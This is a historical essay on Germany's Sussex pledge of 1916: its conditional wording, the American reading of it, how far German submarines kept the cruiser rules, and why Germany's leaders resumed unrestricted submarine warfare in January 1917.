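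Nor did he define "saving human lives". At Charleville, Bethmann Hollweg had asked Gerard about the log of a submarine commander who had spared a ship 120 miles from land because her crew might not reach a harbour. Gerard replied that he had read that morning of another ship, torpedoed in stormy weather at the same distance, whose crew had to take to the boats. He told the chancellor that America wanted passengers and crew in a place of safety before any sinking. Washington had sent Gerard detailed rules on visit and search, but when he offered them to Wilhelm von Stumm, a senior Foreign Office official, Stumm thought it better to leave such details out of the note. Gerard reported that the Germans had the rules anyway, because the telegram had reached him uncoded through their Foreign Office. So when they promised to follow the "general principles" of the law, they knew in some detail what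 the Americans meant by it.

At the end of the note, Jagow wrote that neutrals could not ask Germany to restrict an effective weapon for their sake if its enemy remained free to break international law. He did "not doubt" that the United States would now insist that Britain obey the rules set out in two earlier American protests, of December 1914 and November 1915. If American efforts failed to make all the belligerents follow "the laws of humanity", Germany would face a new situation, in which it reserved "complete liberty of decision".

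If Britain carried on as before, the reservation did not automatically cancel the promise. It allowed Germany to decide again, but Jagow set no deadline, promised no notice and named nobody to judge whether the American efforts had failed. By Helfferich's dates, Britain rejected the November 1915 protest on 24 April, ten days before the German note. On 7 July Britain and France announced that they no longer considered themselves bound by the Declaration of London. So on its own reading Germany could have reclaimed its freedom almost at once. In practice the reservation let the German government reopen the question whenever it chose, although it looks like a bargain with Washington.

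### Two readings of one promise

Wilson drafted an answer. Lansing thought it expressed too much satisfaction and wrote a shorter one that expressed no relief, and Wilson sent a text almost identical to Lansing's. On 8 May Lansing accepted Germany's "abandonment" of its submarine policy and said that the United States would rely on "scrupulous execution" of the new one. He took it for granted that Germany did not mean to make its restraint depend on American negotiations with any other government, though he admitted that parts of the German note could be read that way. To prevent any misunderstanding, he added that his government could not "for a moment entertain, much less discuss" such a suggestion, and that responsibility in such matters was "single, not joint; absolute, not relative."

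In a press statement the same evening, which Wilson approved, Lansing gave a further reason for keeping Britain out of the matter. A treaty required the United States to handle disputes with Britain by an agreed procedure. The United States had offered Germany the same arrangement, and Germany had declined. Lansing added that the United States had no reason to quarrel with Germany over submarines "so long as she lives up to this altered policy".

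Germany never replied. Insisting on the reservation would have brought on the break with the United States that Bethmann Hollweg had just avoided, and accepting Lansing's reading would have given up the freedom that made the concession tolerable to the navy and the German press. By staying silent, Germany avoided both for the moment. Helfferich plainly thought the American answer had changed nothing, since he writes that Germany had not made the concession permanently and had kept a free hand.

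Wilson had little to gain by pressing the point either. He had a public success and owed nothing in return for it. If he had demanded written confirmation and Germany had refused, he would have had to carry out his threat over wording, even though Germany was, as far as anyone knew, keeping its promise. The heading of the U.S. State Department's *German reply of May 4, 1916* (1916) describes the American answer as "accepting the German assurances as unconditional". Washington chose to treat them that way, although Jagow had attached a reservation.

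Gerard writes that he immediately warned Washington to expect a new campaign, perhaps in the autumn and by February or March 1917 at the latest. He published his memoir after the campaign began, so the accuracy of the date is somewhat suspect.

### Did the reversal break the promise?

On 31 January 1917 Germany claimed back "the freedom of action which she reserved" in Jagow's note of 4 May 1916. In his covering letter, *The German Ambassador (Bernstorff) to the Secretary of State*, Bernstorff complained that Britain had persisted in its "war of starvation" despite American efforts to bring it back to the law. The reservation covered that case. But the memorandum he enclosed justified Germany's recovered freedom on the grounds that the Entente had refused a German peace offer and disclosed its intention to destroy Germany's alliance. Jagow's note contained no reservation about peace terms.

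Lansing answered with the letter that broke off relations, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the German Ambassador (Bernstorff)*. He quoted the German order of May 1916 and the paragraph after it, but left out the closing paragraph, in which Germany reserved "complete liberty of decision". He then quoted his own answer of 8 May, noted that Germany had never replied to it, and accused Germany of withdrawing a "solemn assurance" suddenly and "without prior intimation". The withdrawal was sudden, since Bernstorff delivered it on the afternoon before the campaign began. The rest of the accusation is doubtful, because the paragraph Lansing left out of Jagow's note was itself a warning, and according to Gerard the chancellor told him many times that the campaign would resume if America did nothing to arrange a peace.

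Germany's reading fits the text better than the American one. Germany had never given an unconditional promise, and Lansing could not create one by announcing that he took it for granted. Germany's conduct weakens its case, because it let the American reading stand for almost nine months, benefited from the restored relations, and then invoked the reservation partly for a purpose it did not cover. Still, it is fairer to say that Germany applied its reservation too broadly than that it broke an absolute promise.

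Even a valid reservation could not make the sinkings lawful, however. The American claim rested on the cruiser rules, which were older than any German pledge, so Germany could not remove other countries' rights by withdrawing its own assurance. Wilson's April 1916 threat to break off relations did not depend on the assurance either, because it concerned the sinkings themselves.

### Who could detect a violation, and who would punish it?

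Neither government proposed inspectors or a court, so the Americans had to rely on survivors, wreckage and what other governments told them. The *Sussex* was an unusually good case for investigators because it had stayed afloat with pieces of the torpedo in its hull. Even with this evidence, they had trouble identifying the commander responsible. Jusserand (1916), the French ambassador, passed on statements by captured German sailors that wrongly pointed to UB-18 and its commander, Steinbrinck. A month later, a report in the Dominion's *America and Germany* (1916) still blamed him and complained that Germany had not punished him.

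The Americans had less evidence after a sinking in deep water. When a submarine torpedoed the British steamer *Marina* in October 1916, Washington knew the time, the position and the state of the sea within three days. But it had to ask Berlin for the submarine crew's account, and Lansing (1916), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in Germany (Grew)*, requested that the German government investigate its own navy and report. The exception for ships that fled or resisted increased this dependence, because the commander was often the best-placed witness to whether it applied.

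Only Germany could punish a commander. In May 1916 it finally admitted the attack on the *Sussex*, offered compensation and said that the officer had judged too hastily and had been "appropriately punished" (*Germany Admits Sinking of Sussex*, a newspaper report), but it did not say how. Gerard could not find out, according to *Piratical Crimes*, a press report of 23 May, and officials in Washington remarked that the new orders would be only as effective as the penalty for breaking them. A month later the British foreign secretary told Parliament that he had no information either (Hansard, 1916). The actual commander, Herbert Pustkuchen, may have been reprimanded, but he kept his boat until 2 November, by the dates in *UB 29*.

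The United States had threatened Germany itself with one penalty, a break in relations that both sides expected to lead to war. That was too severe for a single doubtful sinking, so a commander's error or a minor evasion was likely to bring another request for an explanation. But when Germany openly returned to its old methods, *Secretary of State Robert Lansing's Memorandum on the Severing of Diplomatic Relations* records that Lansing spent an evening at the White House insisting that Wilson carry out the threat he had made in April 1916. The threat could restrain Germany only while its leaders feared war with America more than they valued an unrestricted campaign.

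## Did Germany keep the pledge while it lasted?

Germany only partly kept the pledge. The navy's orders followed the cruiser rules at first, and its submarines probably made most of their attacks on the surface. But some commanders still torpedoed ships without warning, and in October 1916 the navy relaxed its orders for the Mediterranean. Worldwide losses of merchant ships fell by about 40 percent in May, when Admiral Scheer kept his submarines from attacking trade rather than have them follow the rules. By September, losses were higher than in the month before the pledge.

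### Scheer's refusal

The order to return to the cruiser rules reached Scheer by wireless in late April, while his fleet was on its way to bombard Lowestoft. He recalled all his submarines from the trade routes and announced that the campaign against British commerce had stopped. His memoir, *Germany's High Sea Fleet in the World War*, explains that submarines following the rules around Britain could not succeed and would face the greatest danger. On 30 April the Admiralty Staff told him that the Kaiser approved. The submarines were to serve the fleet, and an order to attack trade again would come when the political and military situation required it. So the navy already regarded the halt as temporary four days before Germany gave the pledge.

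The pledge did not require this halt, and Holtzendorff wanted to keep sinking as many merchant ships as the rules allowed. In May his staff asked Scheer to resume on those terms. Scheer refused, partly because Berlin had withdrawn even the permission to attack armed steamers without warning. On 20 June the Admiralty Staff asked for his position for a memorandum to the Kaiser. He replied that he favoured an unrestricted campaign and objected to anything milder.

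On 23 June Admiral Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, wrote to Scheer urging him to compromise. Müller said that Germany had made its concessions "with rage in our hearts" but could not give up the smaller damage that submarines could still do. He also hinted that the Kaiser might order more of Scheer's boats to the Mediterranean. Bethmann Hollweg visited Scheer on 30 June and opposed an unrestricted campaign, saying it would put the empire's fate "in the hands of a U-boat commander". Scheer came away bitter. He thought the government was letting the public believe in a campaign that hardly existed, and his chief of staff, Trotha, called this use of the submarine a "soporific" for the nation's feelings.

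Meanwhile the submarines worked with the battle fleet. Spindler (1926), a German rear admiral who had worked on submarine construction at the navy ministry, writes that submarines hunted warships alone early in the war, but that in 1916 the navy tried to place groups of them where they could attack the main British fleet during a joint operation. The British Admiralty's *Home Waters, Part VII* (1927), a confidential study for naval officers, remarks that Scheer could point to no striking success from these operations. By autumn these poor results made it harder for him to justify keeping his submarines from attacking merchant ships.

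### The campaign under the cruiser rules

The Mediterranean submarines never stopped attacking trade. A conference paper in *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo* describes the order that the flotilla at the Austro-Hungarian port of Pola received on 9 May. Its commanders could attack merchant ships only on the surface and under the cruiser rules, and had to let passenger steamers pass. While submerged, they could attack only warships, not even armed merchant ships. Lansing had read the German note the same way.

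Even under these limits, U-35, commanded by Arnauld de la Perière, sank 54 vessels totalling about 90,000 tons between 26 July and 30 August, all in surface attacks. According to the same paper, no submarine in either world war had a more successful patrol.

Nearer to Britain, the submarines based in Flanders renewed their attacks in September. Weapons and Warfare quotes the Admiralty Staff's order of 6 October, which put a trade campaign under the rules ahead of naval operations. Scheer received the order the next day, along with instructions to send four submarines to the Mediterranean. He now complied, and the battle fleet had no submarines with it when it sailed on 19 October.

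In the table of losses below, the tonnage column covers British, Allied and neutral ships. Its figures for May to August are calculated from an index in the Admiralty study that sets April's total at 100. The counts of British ships come from the chapter *German Naval Policy, 1916‑1917* in Henry Newbolt's official history, and for June to August they include ships lost to mines.

| Month in 1916 | All nations, tons | British ships, Mediterranean | British ships, elsewhere |
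|---|---|---|---|
| April | 162,466 | – | – |
| May | about 96,800 | – | – |
| June | about 90,200 | 10 | 5 |
| July | about 99,600 | 19 | 9 |
| August | about 151,100 | 12 | 11 |
| September | 206,184 | 19 | 24 |

For most of April, the navy had been free to sink armed enemy ships without warning. In September, under stricter rules, shipping losses were 27 percent higher. This contradicts Scheer's claim that a campaign under such rules could not succeed, although the rules may still have reduced sinkings, since more submarines were available by September.

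British losses continued at about September's rate or slightly above it. Hansard (1917) records that submarines and mines sank 30 British ships in the first eighteen days of December and 26 in the same part of January. Britain lost 49 ships totalling 153,666 tons in all of January, including losses to surface raiders, according to official totals quoted in a forum discussion, *British merchant shipping losses 1917* (historydavid, 2007). Across all nations, the Naval History and Heritage Command's comparison with 1915 implies that submarines sank nearly three times as much shipping per month in this period as in the first unrestricted campaign.

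Neutrals suffered heavily from the revival. They lost only about 4,200 tons in July, but 41 ships of 69,486 tons in September, a third of the total. Twenty-seven of those ships were Norwegian. The Admiralty attributed such losses to the neutrals' lack of guns and coastal protection, and to its own inability to give their captains the routes it prescribed for British ships. The cruiser rules probably added to the problem, because a submarine that had to surface before attacking was safer beside an unarmed ship than beside a British one that might carry a gun. The pledge therefore gave neutral crews a warning but did little to save their ships. Newbolt argues that German naval leaders expected Wilson to find it hard to object unless Americans lost lives or property.

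### How often did submarines attack without warning?

Newbolt writes that the commanders paid no great attention to Germany's promises and that ships were "frequently torpedoed without warning". Hurd, summarising the same period, refers to an "increasing disregard at sea of German pledges". Both men wrote official histories for Britain, which had fought the submarines, and Newbolt is openly contemptuous of the German admirals. He describes several cases but does not count the attacks without warning, so "frequently" could mean a few a month or most attacks.

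There is better evidence that violations were not the general practice. The Admiralty study describes September's high losses as a success "obtained under conditions of cruiser warfare". The study is also British, but it was written for officers who needed to understand the campaign, so there was less reason to dwell on German bad faith. The figures in Hansard also support this view. British losses rose from 26 ships in the first eighteen days of January 1917 to 66 in the same part of February, after Germany had withdrawn the pledge. If most commanders had already been ignoring the rules, lifting them should have made less difference, although the German navy may also have made a greater effort that month.

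The navy also weakened the pledge by changing its orders for the Mediterranean on 12 October. Commanders could now sink armed ships without warning if they had definitely recognised them as enemy vessels (*Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo*). This restored the policy of February 1916. Germany could argue that it had never formally abandoned that policy, but the new order breached the pledge as the Americans read it. After 12 October, a commander who attacked without warning was therefore not necessarily disobeying orders.

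### U-53, the *Marina* and the *Arabia*

On 7 October 1916 the German submarine U-53 arrived at Newport, Rhode Island, after crossing the Atlantic, and the American naval commandant received her captain, Hans Rose, courteously. She then sank five ships near the Nantucket lightship. The Long, Long Trail's *Timeline of October 1916* dates the sinkings to 8 October. The Germans defended them by saying that U-53 had stayed outside territorial waters and followed the cruiser rules.

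Americans were still furious, because Germany had brought the submarine war to their side of the Atlantic and U-53 had been able to steer by American navigational marks. Wilson warned Bernstorff that it must not happen again. But the anger soon passed, and within days the pro-German newspapers were praising the voyage. Public attention turned to a dispute with Britain over intercepted mail and then to the presidential election. Newbolt doubts that Holtzendorff consulted the political leaders before he sent U-53. As long as a submarine obeyed the rules, the navy could treat its destination as a purely military matter, even when the diplomatic risk was obvious.

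The more serious cases began later in the month. A submarine shelled the British steamer *Rowanmore* off Ireland while her crew, which included Americans, was lowering the boats. Two days later another torpedoed the *Marina* without warning off Cork in a heavy sea. Six of the 51 Americans on board drowned. The same day, a submarine sank the American steamer *Lanao* off Cape St Vincent, although she carried no contraband. In early November a submarine torpedoed the large British liner *Arabia* in the Mediterranean, again without warning.

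The German government called the *Marina* a horse transport in British service. She was due to carry horses for the British army on her next voyage from America, but Newbolt says she was sailing on her owners' business and under their orders. Germany also claimed that the *Arabia* was in government service, which Newbolt says Britain easily disproved. In both cases Germany argued that the ship was not an ordinary merchant vessel. It did not claim that the pledge had lapsed, although Britain had still not met the expectations in Jagow's note.

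Washington's response was slow. Between 30 October and 18 November it raised the *Rowanmore*, *Marina*, *Arabia*, *Lanao* and several other cases with Berlin, according to the document list in the 1916 *Papers*. On 29 November it told Germany that Wilson was willing to help arrange peace if the submarine sinkings and the deportation of Belgian workers stopped. Investigating each sinking and waiting for German answers took until mid-December. By then both Germany and Wilson were making peace proposals, and the American government did not press its protests.

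Bernstorff concluded that the incidents had not mattered. Newbolt thinks this assumption was dangerous, because Wilson may have lost trust in Germany but kept quiet to protect his chances as a mediator. Wilson's private opinion is hard to establish, but German leaders could reasonably infer from his actions that isolated violations would not lead to a break in relations. He gave Bernstorff a warning over a voyage that Germany could defend under the cruiser rules, and after a torpedo attack without warning killed six Americans, he did not carry out the threat he had made in April.

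Newbolt blames the violations on confusion and conflicting aims in the German government at least as much as on deliberate bad faith. The chancellor needed good relations with Washington to seek peace, while Holtzendorff was sending submarines into more and more areas and pressing for an end to the restrictions.

### The submarine fleet doubles

The pledge did not limit the number of submarines Germany could build. Herwig gives an average strength of 48 boats in 1915 and 58 in 1916, and a total of 111 on 1 February 1917. Abbatiello counts 52 operational boats on 1 March 1916 and 105 on 1 February 1917. By either count, the navy had about twice as many submarines when it dropped the pledge as in the year it made the pledge.

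This looks like preparation for a new campaign, but the building orders suggest poor planning. According to Herwig, the Navy Office ordered 29 boats in 1914, 72 in 1915 and 86 in 1916, but signed no contracts between September 1915 and May 1916. The gap began around the time of the Arabic pledge and included the weeks in early 1916 when Holtzendorff was promising to defeat Britain within six months. A navy preparing carefully for that campaign would have ordered more submarines. The shipyards also ran late, delivering only 12 boats on time, 50 six months late and 114 nine months late.

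If Herwig's dates are right, the boats that doubled the fleet by February 1917 were ordered before September 1915, well before the Sussex pledge. He also writes that no boat ordered from May 1916 onwards was finished in time to serve. That is hard to reconcile with Spindler's figure of 343 new submarines commissioned during the war, since Herwig counts only 101 orders in 1914 and 1915. But given the construction delays, boats ordered in May 1916 could hardly have been ready by February 1917, so this disagreement does not affect the explanation for the fleet's growth up to then.

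The new orders in 1916 show that the navy expected to need more submarines, but it could have used them with the fleet or under the cruiser rules as well as in an unrestricted campaign. The Kaiser's instruction of 30 April is stronger evidence that Germany intended to return to attacks on trade, although it did not specify under what rules. Germany was keeping the option open, and late deliveries from old contracts made it more attractive each month.

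Britain used the same months to prepare. According to the Admiralty study, the restricted campaign "acted like a vaccine". It alarmed the British enough that they began a major effort against submarines in December 1916, two months before the unrestricted campaign resumed. This account is more convincing than Spindler's complaint that the "complete discontinuation" of the submarine war from the summer of 1915 until 1917 saved Germany's enemies by giving them time to organise their defences. The submarine war had not stopped completely, since merchant losses came to more than 600,000 tons between May and September 1916 alone.

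## Why did Germany's leaders drop the pledge in January 1917?

Germany dropped the Sussex pledge because its army leaders saw no other way to win the war and the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, could no longer overrule them. He had hoped that peace talks would make an unrestricted submarine campaign unnecessary. When the Entente turned down his offer at the end of December 1916, he had nothing else to propose, and he gave way on 9 January 1917.

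Nearly everyone involved explained the decision after it had ended in defeat, when the generals wanted to show that they had no choice and the civilians wanted to show that they had resisted it. Six of the parliamentary committee's seven members agreed on a majority report in June 1920. The seventh, Schultz-Bromberg, who had joined only ten days earlier, wrote a minority report accusing the other six of party politics. Gay reprints parts of both reports.

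### The army asks for time

Romania entered the war against Germany and its allies on 27 August 1916, when Austria-Hungary had barely survived a Russian offensive. Within two days the Kaiser replaced Falkenhayn, whose attack on Verdun was failing, with Hindenburg. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, had urged the change because he thought Germany could not fight a long war without its popular heroes at the head of the army. Hindenburg received no new legal powers, but Bethmann Hollweg later told the committee that the public would not have tolerated a government known to oppose Hindenburg, according to Newbolt's *German Naval Policy, 1916‑1917*.

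On 31 August the new army leaders met the admirals and ministers at Pless. Holtzendorff wanted to begin the unrestricted campaign, arguing that the United States could do little harm because it had no spare ships. He also doubted that Germany's allies could bear another winter of war. Jagow answered that other neutrals would follow America and treat Germany "like a mad dog". He said that Britain put pressure on neutral traders, whereas Germany would be destroying ships and lives. Helfferich expected a catastrophe. Capelle, whose calm assessment of the cruiser rules had helped the chancellor in April, now said that only an unrestricted campaign could lead to peace.

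The generals put the decision off because they were short of men. Ludendorff said that every available soldier had to go to Romania, and that if Denmark and the Netherlands declared war, "we shall not be able to oppose them". Hindenburg agreed that the question had to wait and said he would "make the time for it known".

This gave the chancellor his delay, but the reason for it would disappear once Germany had beaten Romania. He also told the Reichstag in September that the timing depended on Hindenburg, which encouraged people to look to the field marshal for the decision. Ludendorff complains in his memoir that this dragged the army into politics, but the army leaders soon used the chancellor's statement. On 5 October Hindenburg wrote that the chancellor had left the decision to the Supreme Army Command. Bethmann Hollweg denied it, and Newbolt found nothing in the minutes of the August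 meeting to support Hindenburg. The chancellor insisted that he alone was constitutionally responsible for a step that affected foreign relations, but conceded that the field marshal's opinion would carry great weight.

The navy was meanwhile lobbying Ludendorff. In September the Admiralty Staff sent Captain von Bülow to see him, and Bülow soon heard that Ludendorff favoured an unrestricted campaign as soon as the army's position was secure. In a private note, Bülow wrote that the chancellor was using "this Danish spectre" to frighten the general, and suggested collecting reports from naval attachés to weaken the fear. Later that autumn Trotha, Scheer's chief of staff, agreed with Ludendorff that Germany should not adopt "a half U‑boat war".

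By the end of September the army leaders were already proposing to recover "the freedom of action which we reserved in the Note of May 4". On 1 October Holtzendorff told the chancellor that they wanted to begin on the 18th. Bethmann Hollweg protested, and the generals said there had been a mistake. Three days later the Kaiser told Holtzendorff that an intensified campaign was out of the question for the moment.

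### The Reichstag defers to Hindenburg

The chancellor had relied on the Centre Party, the largest group in the Reichstag, to prevent a majority for unrestricted submarine warfare. When the budget committee discussed the subject again in early October, Helfferich warned its members that if Germany tried such a campaign and it failed, the country would be lost for centuries. On 7 October the Centre's members put a declaration on record that left the chancellor responsible for the decision but said he should base it essentially on the view of the Supreme Army Command. If he chose an unrestricted campaign, the declaration added, the Reichstag would agree.

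The committee of inquiry later described this as a Reichstag resolution. Helfferich, who was present, says the budget committee took no formal decision and that the declaration came from the Centre Party alone. The declaration still had much the same effect as a resolution, because everyone now knew that the chancellor would have no majority if he opposed Hindenburg.

Deputies had some good reasons to change their minds. Germany had more and better submarines than in the spring, and harvests had been poor in Britain and North America. American shells were killing German soldiers on the Somme, where Britain and France had been attacking since July. Wilson had not made Britain relax its blockade, as Germany had hoped when it gave the pledge.

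Deputies were also badly informed, partly because of the navy. Newbolt judges that the Admiralty Staff censored articles about submarines as unfairly as Tirpitz's office had before it. According to Herwig, one of Tirpitz's officers told the Federal Council, which represented the German states, in March 1916 that there were 54 submarines in commission and 204 "ready for service". The navy had about fifty ready, while people in Berlin talked of 300 or more. Bethmann Hollweg corrected the figures for the state governments but could not do so in public because of secrecy.

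The army suppressed unwelcome information too. Franz von Papen, the former military attaché in Washington, had warned Falkenhayn that Germany would lose the war if America joined its enemies. When Papen wanted to explain America's resources to the press, the army's head of information stopped him. Reichstag deputies had promised to follow the generals, but the committee's majority found that they had done so without knowing of such warnings, of the army's own doubts about winning on land, or of the government's request for Wilson to mediate.

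### Peace talks as the alternative

Bernstorff saw German policy as a race between peace negotiations and unrestricted submarine war. Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Wilson would bring the two sides to a conference and then leave them to settle territorial questions themselves. House had given the Germans that impression when he visited Berlin in January 1916. But he had also told British and French ministers that if Germany refused reasonable terms, including the return of Alsace-Lorraine to France, the United States would enter the war on their side. Britain and France did not take up the offer, and the chancellor never learned of it. Newbolt thinks the chancellor would probably have stopped opposing the submarine campaign if he had known.

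In September the Kaiser allowed the chancellor to have Bernstorff press Wilson for an early peace move. Wilson would not act before the presidential election in November. On 21 November Bernstorff reported that Wilson meant to act before the New Year and wanted Germany to say as little as possible about peace until then. But Wilson still hesitated. Germany had begun deporting Belgian workers and its submarines were still causing incidents, so American opinion was hostile to any step that seemed to help Berlin.

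The German government decided to make its own peace offer. Burián, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, had been urging a peace move because his country was close to exhaustion. Helfferich also recommended an open offer, and the Kaiser approved it as a moral act. The government waited until Bucharest fell on 6 December so that the offer would not look like a sign of weakness. On 12 December Germany and its allies proposed negotiations but named no terms. Privately, Germany wanted the Belgian Congo, the French mining district of Briey and an indemnity from France. It also wanted guarantees from Belgium, and would seek to annex Liège if it did not get them. Most of the committee thought Germany could have obtained such terms only by defeating the Entente completely. Bethmann Hollweg said he had regarded them as a maximum from which he could bargain down.

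Newbolt concludes that Germany's whole peace policy was a preparation for the submarine campaign. His best evidence is a telegram of 1 October, in which the chancellor wrote that if Wilson appealed for peace and Britain refused, Germany could "morally justify the withdrawal of our promise to America". On 8 December, Hindenburg accepted the German peace offer only on condition that unrestricted submarine warfare begin at the end of January.

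This is convincing about Hindenburg but less so about the chancellor. Bethmann Hollweg sent his telegram to stop the generals from starting the campaign that month, so he had good reason to present his peace policy in a way that would appeal to them. On 19 December he was still telling Hindenburg that the Entente might agree, with reservations, to talk. He later said that a hopeful answer would have let him defeat the demand for the submarine campaign. He wanted the offer to succeed, but he had also promised the generals that a refusal would be useful to them.

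Wilson's own note reached Berlin on 21 December. He asked both sides to state the terms on which they would end the war. Germany had wanted him to intervene for months, but on 26 December it avoided his question and proposed that the warring countries meet directly. Zimmermann, by now foreign secretary, later admitted to the budget committee that the German offer had been meant to keep Wilson out. The committee of inquiry thought the government had turned against Wilson because supporters of the submarine campaign now dominated its policy.

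The Entente was no more willing to compromise. The British War Cabinet agreed unanimously to reject the German offer, and the Entente called it insincere in its joint reply of 30 December. On 10 January the Entente answered Wilson with demands that included the return of provinces taken in earlier wars, freedom for the Czechs and other peoples under foreign rule, and the removal of the Turks from Europe.

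The Germans later disagreed about whether peace had been possible. Helfferich argued that only a broken Germany could have accepted the Entente's demands. The committee's majority pointed out that the Entente depended on American loans, and that the American central bank had just warned American banks against buying more British securities. British ministers were worried, and Lord Robert Cecil, who ran the blockade, advised them to give Wilson no excuse for using economic pressure. According to House, Wilson dismissed the Entente's terms as "a piece of bluff". An early peace was unlikely because the British cabinet was unanimous, but Wilson had not yet used his strongest means of persuasion, and the submarine campaign removed his reason to try.

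### The meetings at Pless

The generals pressed for submarine warfare before the German offer was formally refused. David Lloyd George, the new British prime minister, spoke against the offer on 19 December. The next day Ludendorff telegraphed that submarine warfare should begin "with the greatest vigour". On 26 December Hindenburg told the chancellor that, whoever was constitutionally responsible, he would do everything he could to bring about the measures he thought right.

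Bethmann Hollweg went to Pless on 29 December with Helfferich and Zimmermann. The army wanted to announce at once that submarines would sink armed merchant ships without warning. On the journey, Helfferich had objected that this would ruin both peace moves and make the German offer look like a fraud. The generals received the ministers coldly but gave up the demand after a short discussion. Helfferich thought they did so because they were interested only in the full campaign. The chancellor would not commit himself on the full campaign until he knew the Entente's final position. He said the Kaiser would have to decide if he and the generals could not agree.

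Hindenburg, Ludendorff and Holtzendorff met without the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, on 8 January. Newbolt prints the minutes, which he compares to the records of a conspiracy. Holtzendorff asked what they should do if the chancellor would not join them. "That is just what I am racking my brain about," Hindenburg replied. Holtzendorff suggested that Hindenburg become chancellor himself, but Hindenburg refused because he could not speak in the Reichstag. Holtzendorff ruled out Tirpitz and the former chancellor Bernhard von Bülow because the Kaiser disliked them. The committee's majority wrote that the three men decided to replace Bethmann Hollweg if he resisted. They clearly intended to, but they had not settled on a successor.

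They also accepted that America might fight. "We are counting on the possibility of war with the United States," Hindenburg said, and added, "Things cannot be worse than they are now." Ludendorff later explained the calculation. He expected five or six American divisions in the first year, and many more afterwards if the submarines failed. He did not expect American factories to produce many more munitions, because they were already working at full capacity for the Entente. He thought the submarines would decide the war within a year, before a large American army could arrive, though he did not take literally the navy's forecast of victory within five or six months.

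When Bethmann Hollweg reached Pless on the morning of 9 January, Admiral Müller told him the Kaiser had made up his mind. The generals said they could not answer for the war unless the campaign began by 1 February. They were ready to take responsibility for the military consequences, including American intervention.

Helfferich had stayed in Berlin. He spent the night writing a critique of Holtzendorff's memorandum of 22 December and telegraphed it to Pless that morning. He asked only for a delay of a few weeks, until Germany knew how the Entente would answer Wilson. British grain stocks were shrinking, so he thought the campaign would work better if it started later. Holtzendorff insisted that he could no longer vouch for success if it began after 1 February. That deadline made even a short delay look like giving up the campaign.

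The council with the Kaiser that evening lasted about half an hour. The chancellor said nobody could prove the campaign would succeed, and that he rated American help to the Entente more highly than the generals did. He called submarine warfare "the last card", but said that if the military authorities thought it essential, "I am not in a position to contradict them." According to the committee's majority, nobody discussed Wilson's efforts. Ludendorff remembered the chancellor mentioning them, but only to say he expected nothing from a new attempt.

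Bethmann Hollweg considered resigning. He stayed because he believed that his departure would alarm Germany's allies and divide the country just as the campaign was starting, without stopping it. When Helfferich heard that the decision was final, he also wanted to resign, but the chancellor talked him out of it with much the same arguments. The committee's majority judged both men harshly for allowing a campaign they believed would harm the country. It suggested that they could have refused responsibility and made the Reichstag choose openly between a negotiated peace and war with America. Bethmann Hollweg thought a public fight against Hindenburg would be reckless and disastrous. He was probably right that he would have lost, but his loyalty won him little goodwill from the generals, who asked the Kaiser for a new chancellor the day after the decision.

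### Wilson's last offer

The government kept the decision secret until 31 January. Meanwhile Bernstorff, who already had his instructions, begged for a postponement and a month for neutral ships to leave the danger zone. He got only a limited grace period for neutral ships already on their way. On 22 January Wilson told the Senate that Europe needed a peace without victory. Bernstorff saw the speech as a chance for Germany, but Helfferich thought it showed bias because Wilson had treated the Entente's demands as something to discuss.

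On 27 January Bernstorff reported that House had come to him with a new offer. Wilson believed he could bring about a peace conference soon if Germany told him its terms. Bernstorff asked Berlin to let him hold back the announcement of the submarine campaign. The telegram reached the chancellor the following evening, and Helfferich had never seen him so excited. The chancellor left for Pless that night.

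On 29 January Germany sent Wilson its terms in confidence, including the restoration of Belgium subject to guarantees, but refused to hold back the announcement. It said the submarines had already sailed and most were now out of reach. It also said it would stop the campaign immediately if Wilson found a promising basis for negotiations.

Some boats were stationed far to the west of Ireland, so reaching them all in three days may have been impossible. But Germany could have called back the boats it could reach, warned Washington about the others and apologised for any accidents, as it had done before. The committee's majority doubted the navy's claim and also thought it unimportant, because by then nobody had the power to reverse the decision. Ludendorff's account supports the majority. He says that the chancellor did not propose a postponement at the meeting, which was short.

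### What had changed since May 1916?

Several of the usual explanations for the reversal were already true when Germany gave the pledge. Falkenhayn doubted that the army could win alone, the navy was promising victory within months, and the blockade and American arms sales were under way. The table shows what had changed by January 1917, using Abbatiello's submarine figures.

| | Spring 1916 | January 1917 |
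|---|---|---|
| Head of the army | Falkenhayn, weakened by Verdun | Hindenburg, a national hero |
| Capelle, navy secretary | Content with the cruiser rules | In favour of an unrestricted campaign |
| Centre Party | Supported the chancellor | Promised to follow the army leaders |
| Operational submarines | 52 | 105 |
| Romania | Neutral, but a possible enemy | Largely defeated |
| Grain harvest in North America | Plentiful (1915) | Poor (1916) |
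| Peace | Hope that Wilson would mediate | German offer refused |

The military stalemate explains why the generals wanted the campaign, but not why they got it in 1917 rather than 1916. They had certainly become more pessimistic. Ludendorff expected attacks even heavier than the Somme in the spring and wrote that "if the war lasted our defeat seemed inevitable". Newbolt notes that Ludendorff and Hindenburg had still been confident enough in November to demand harsh peace terms. Ludendorff told the committee that a French attack at Verdun on 15 December had decided him, but Hindenburg had asked for the campaign a week before that. Newbolt suspects that new information about food shortages shocked them, though he found no document to prove it. The fall of Bucharest explains the date of Hindenburg's request more simply, because it removed the danger that had held the generals back in August.

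The army's power over the civilians explains more. In the spring of 1916 the head of the army twice demanded unrestricted submarine warfare, and both times the Kaiser sided with the chancellor against it. In January 1917 the chancellor expressed similar doubts, but the Kaiser sided with the army. The most obvious difference was Hindenburg's prestige. Germany also had twice as many submarines, which made it much harder for the chancellor to argue, as he had in 1916, that it had too few.

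Public opinion mattered mainly because it left the chancellor without support. He thought it impossible that popular demand had influenced the generals' judgement, although Holtzendorff told them on 8 January that the people and the army were crying out for the campaign. The navy's censorship shows that this demand was not entirely spontaneous. That month an official at headquarters reported in confidence that Hindenburg and Ludendorff had staged enthusiasm too, by arranging many of the loyal telegrams that were pleasing the Kaiser.

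Schultz-Bromberg attributed the decision to failed diplomacy. He argued that the ministers accepted the campaign with a heavy heart, and only when they believed that peace efforts had failed for good. He also complained that the committee had broken off its questioning of Hindenburg and Ludendorff because they were tired, and had never resumed it. His account fits the ministers but not the generals, who had set a date for the campaign before Germany made its peace offer and got their decision the day before the Entente answered Wilson. The Entente's refusal took away the chancellor's last argument against what the army was already demanding.

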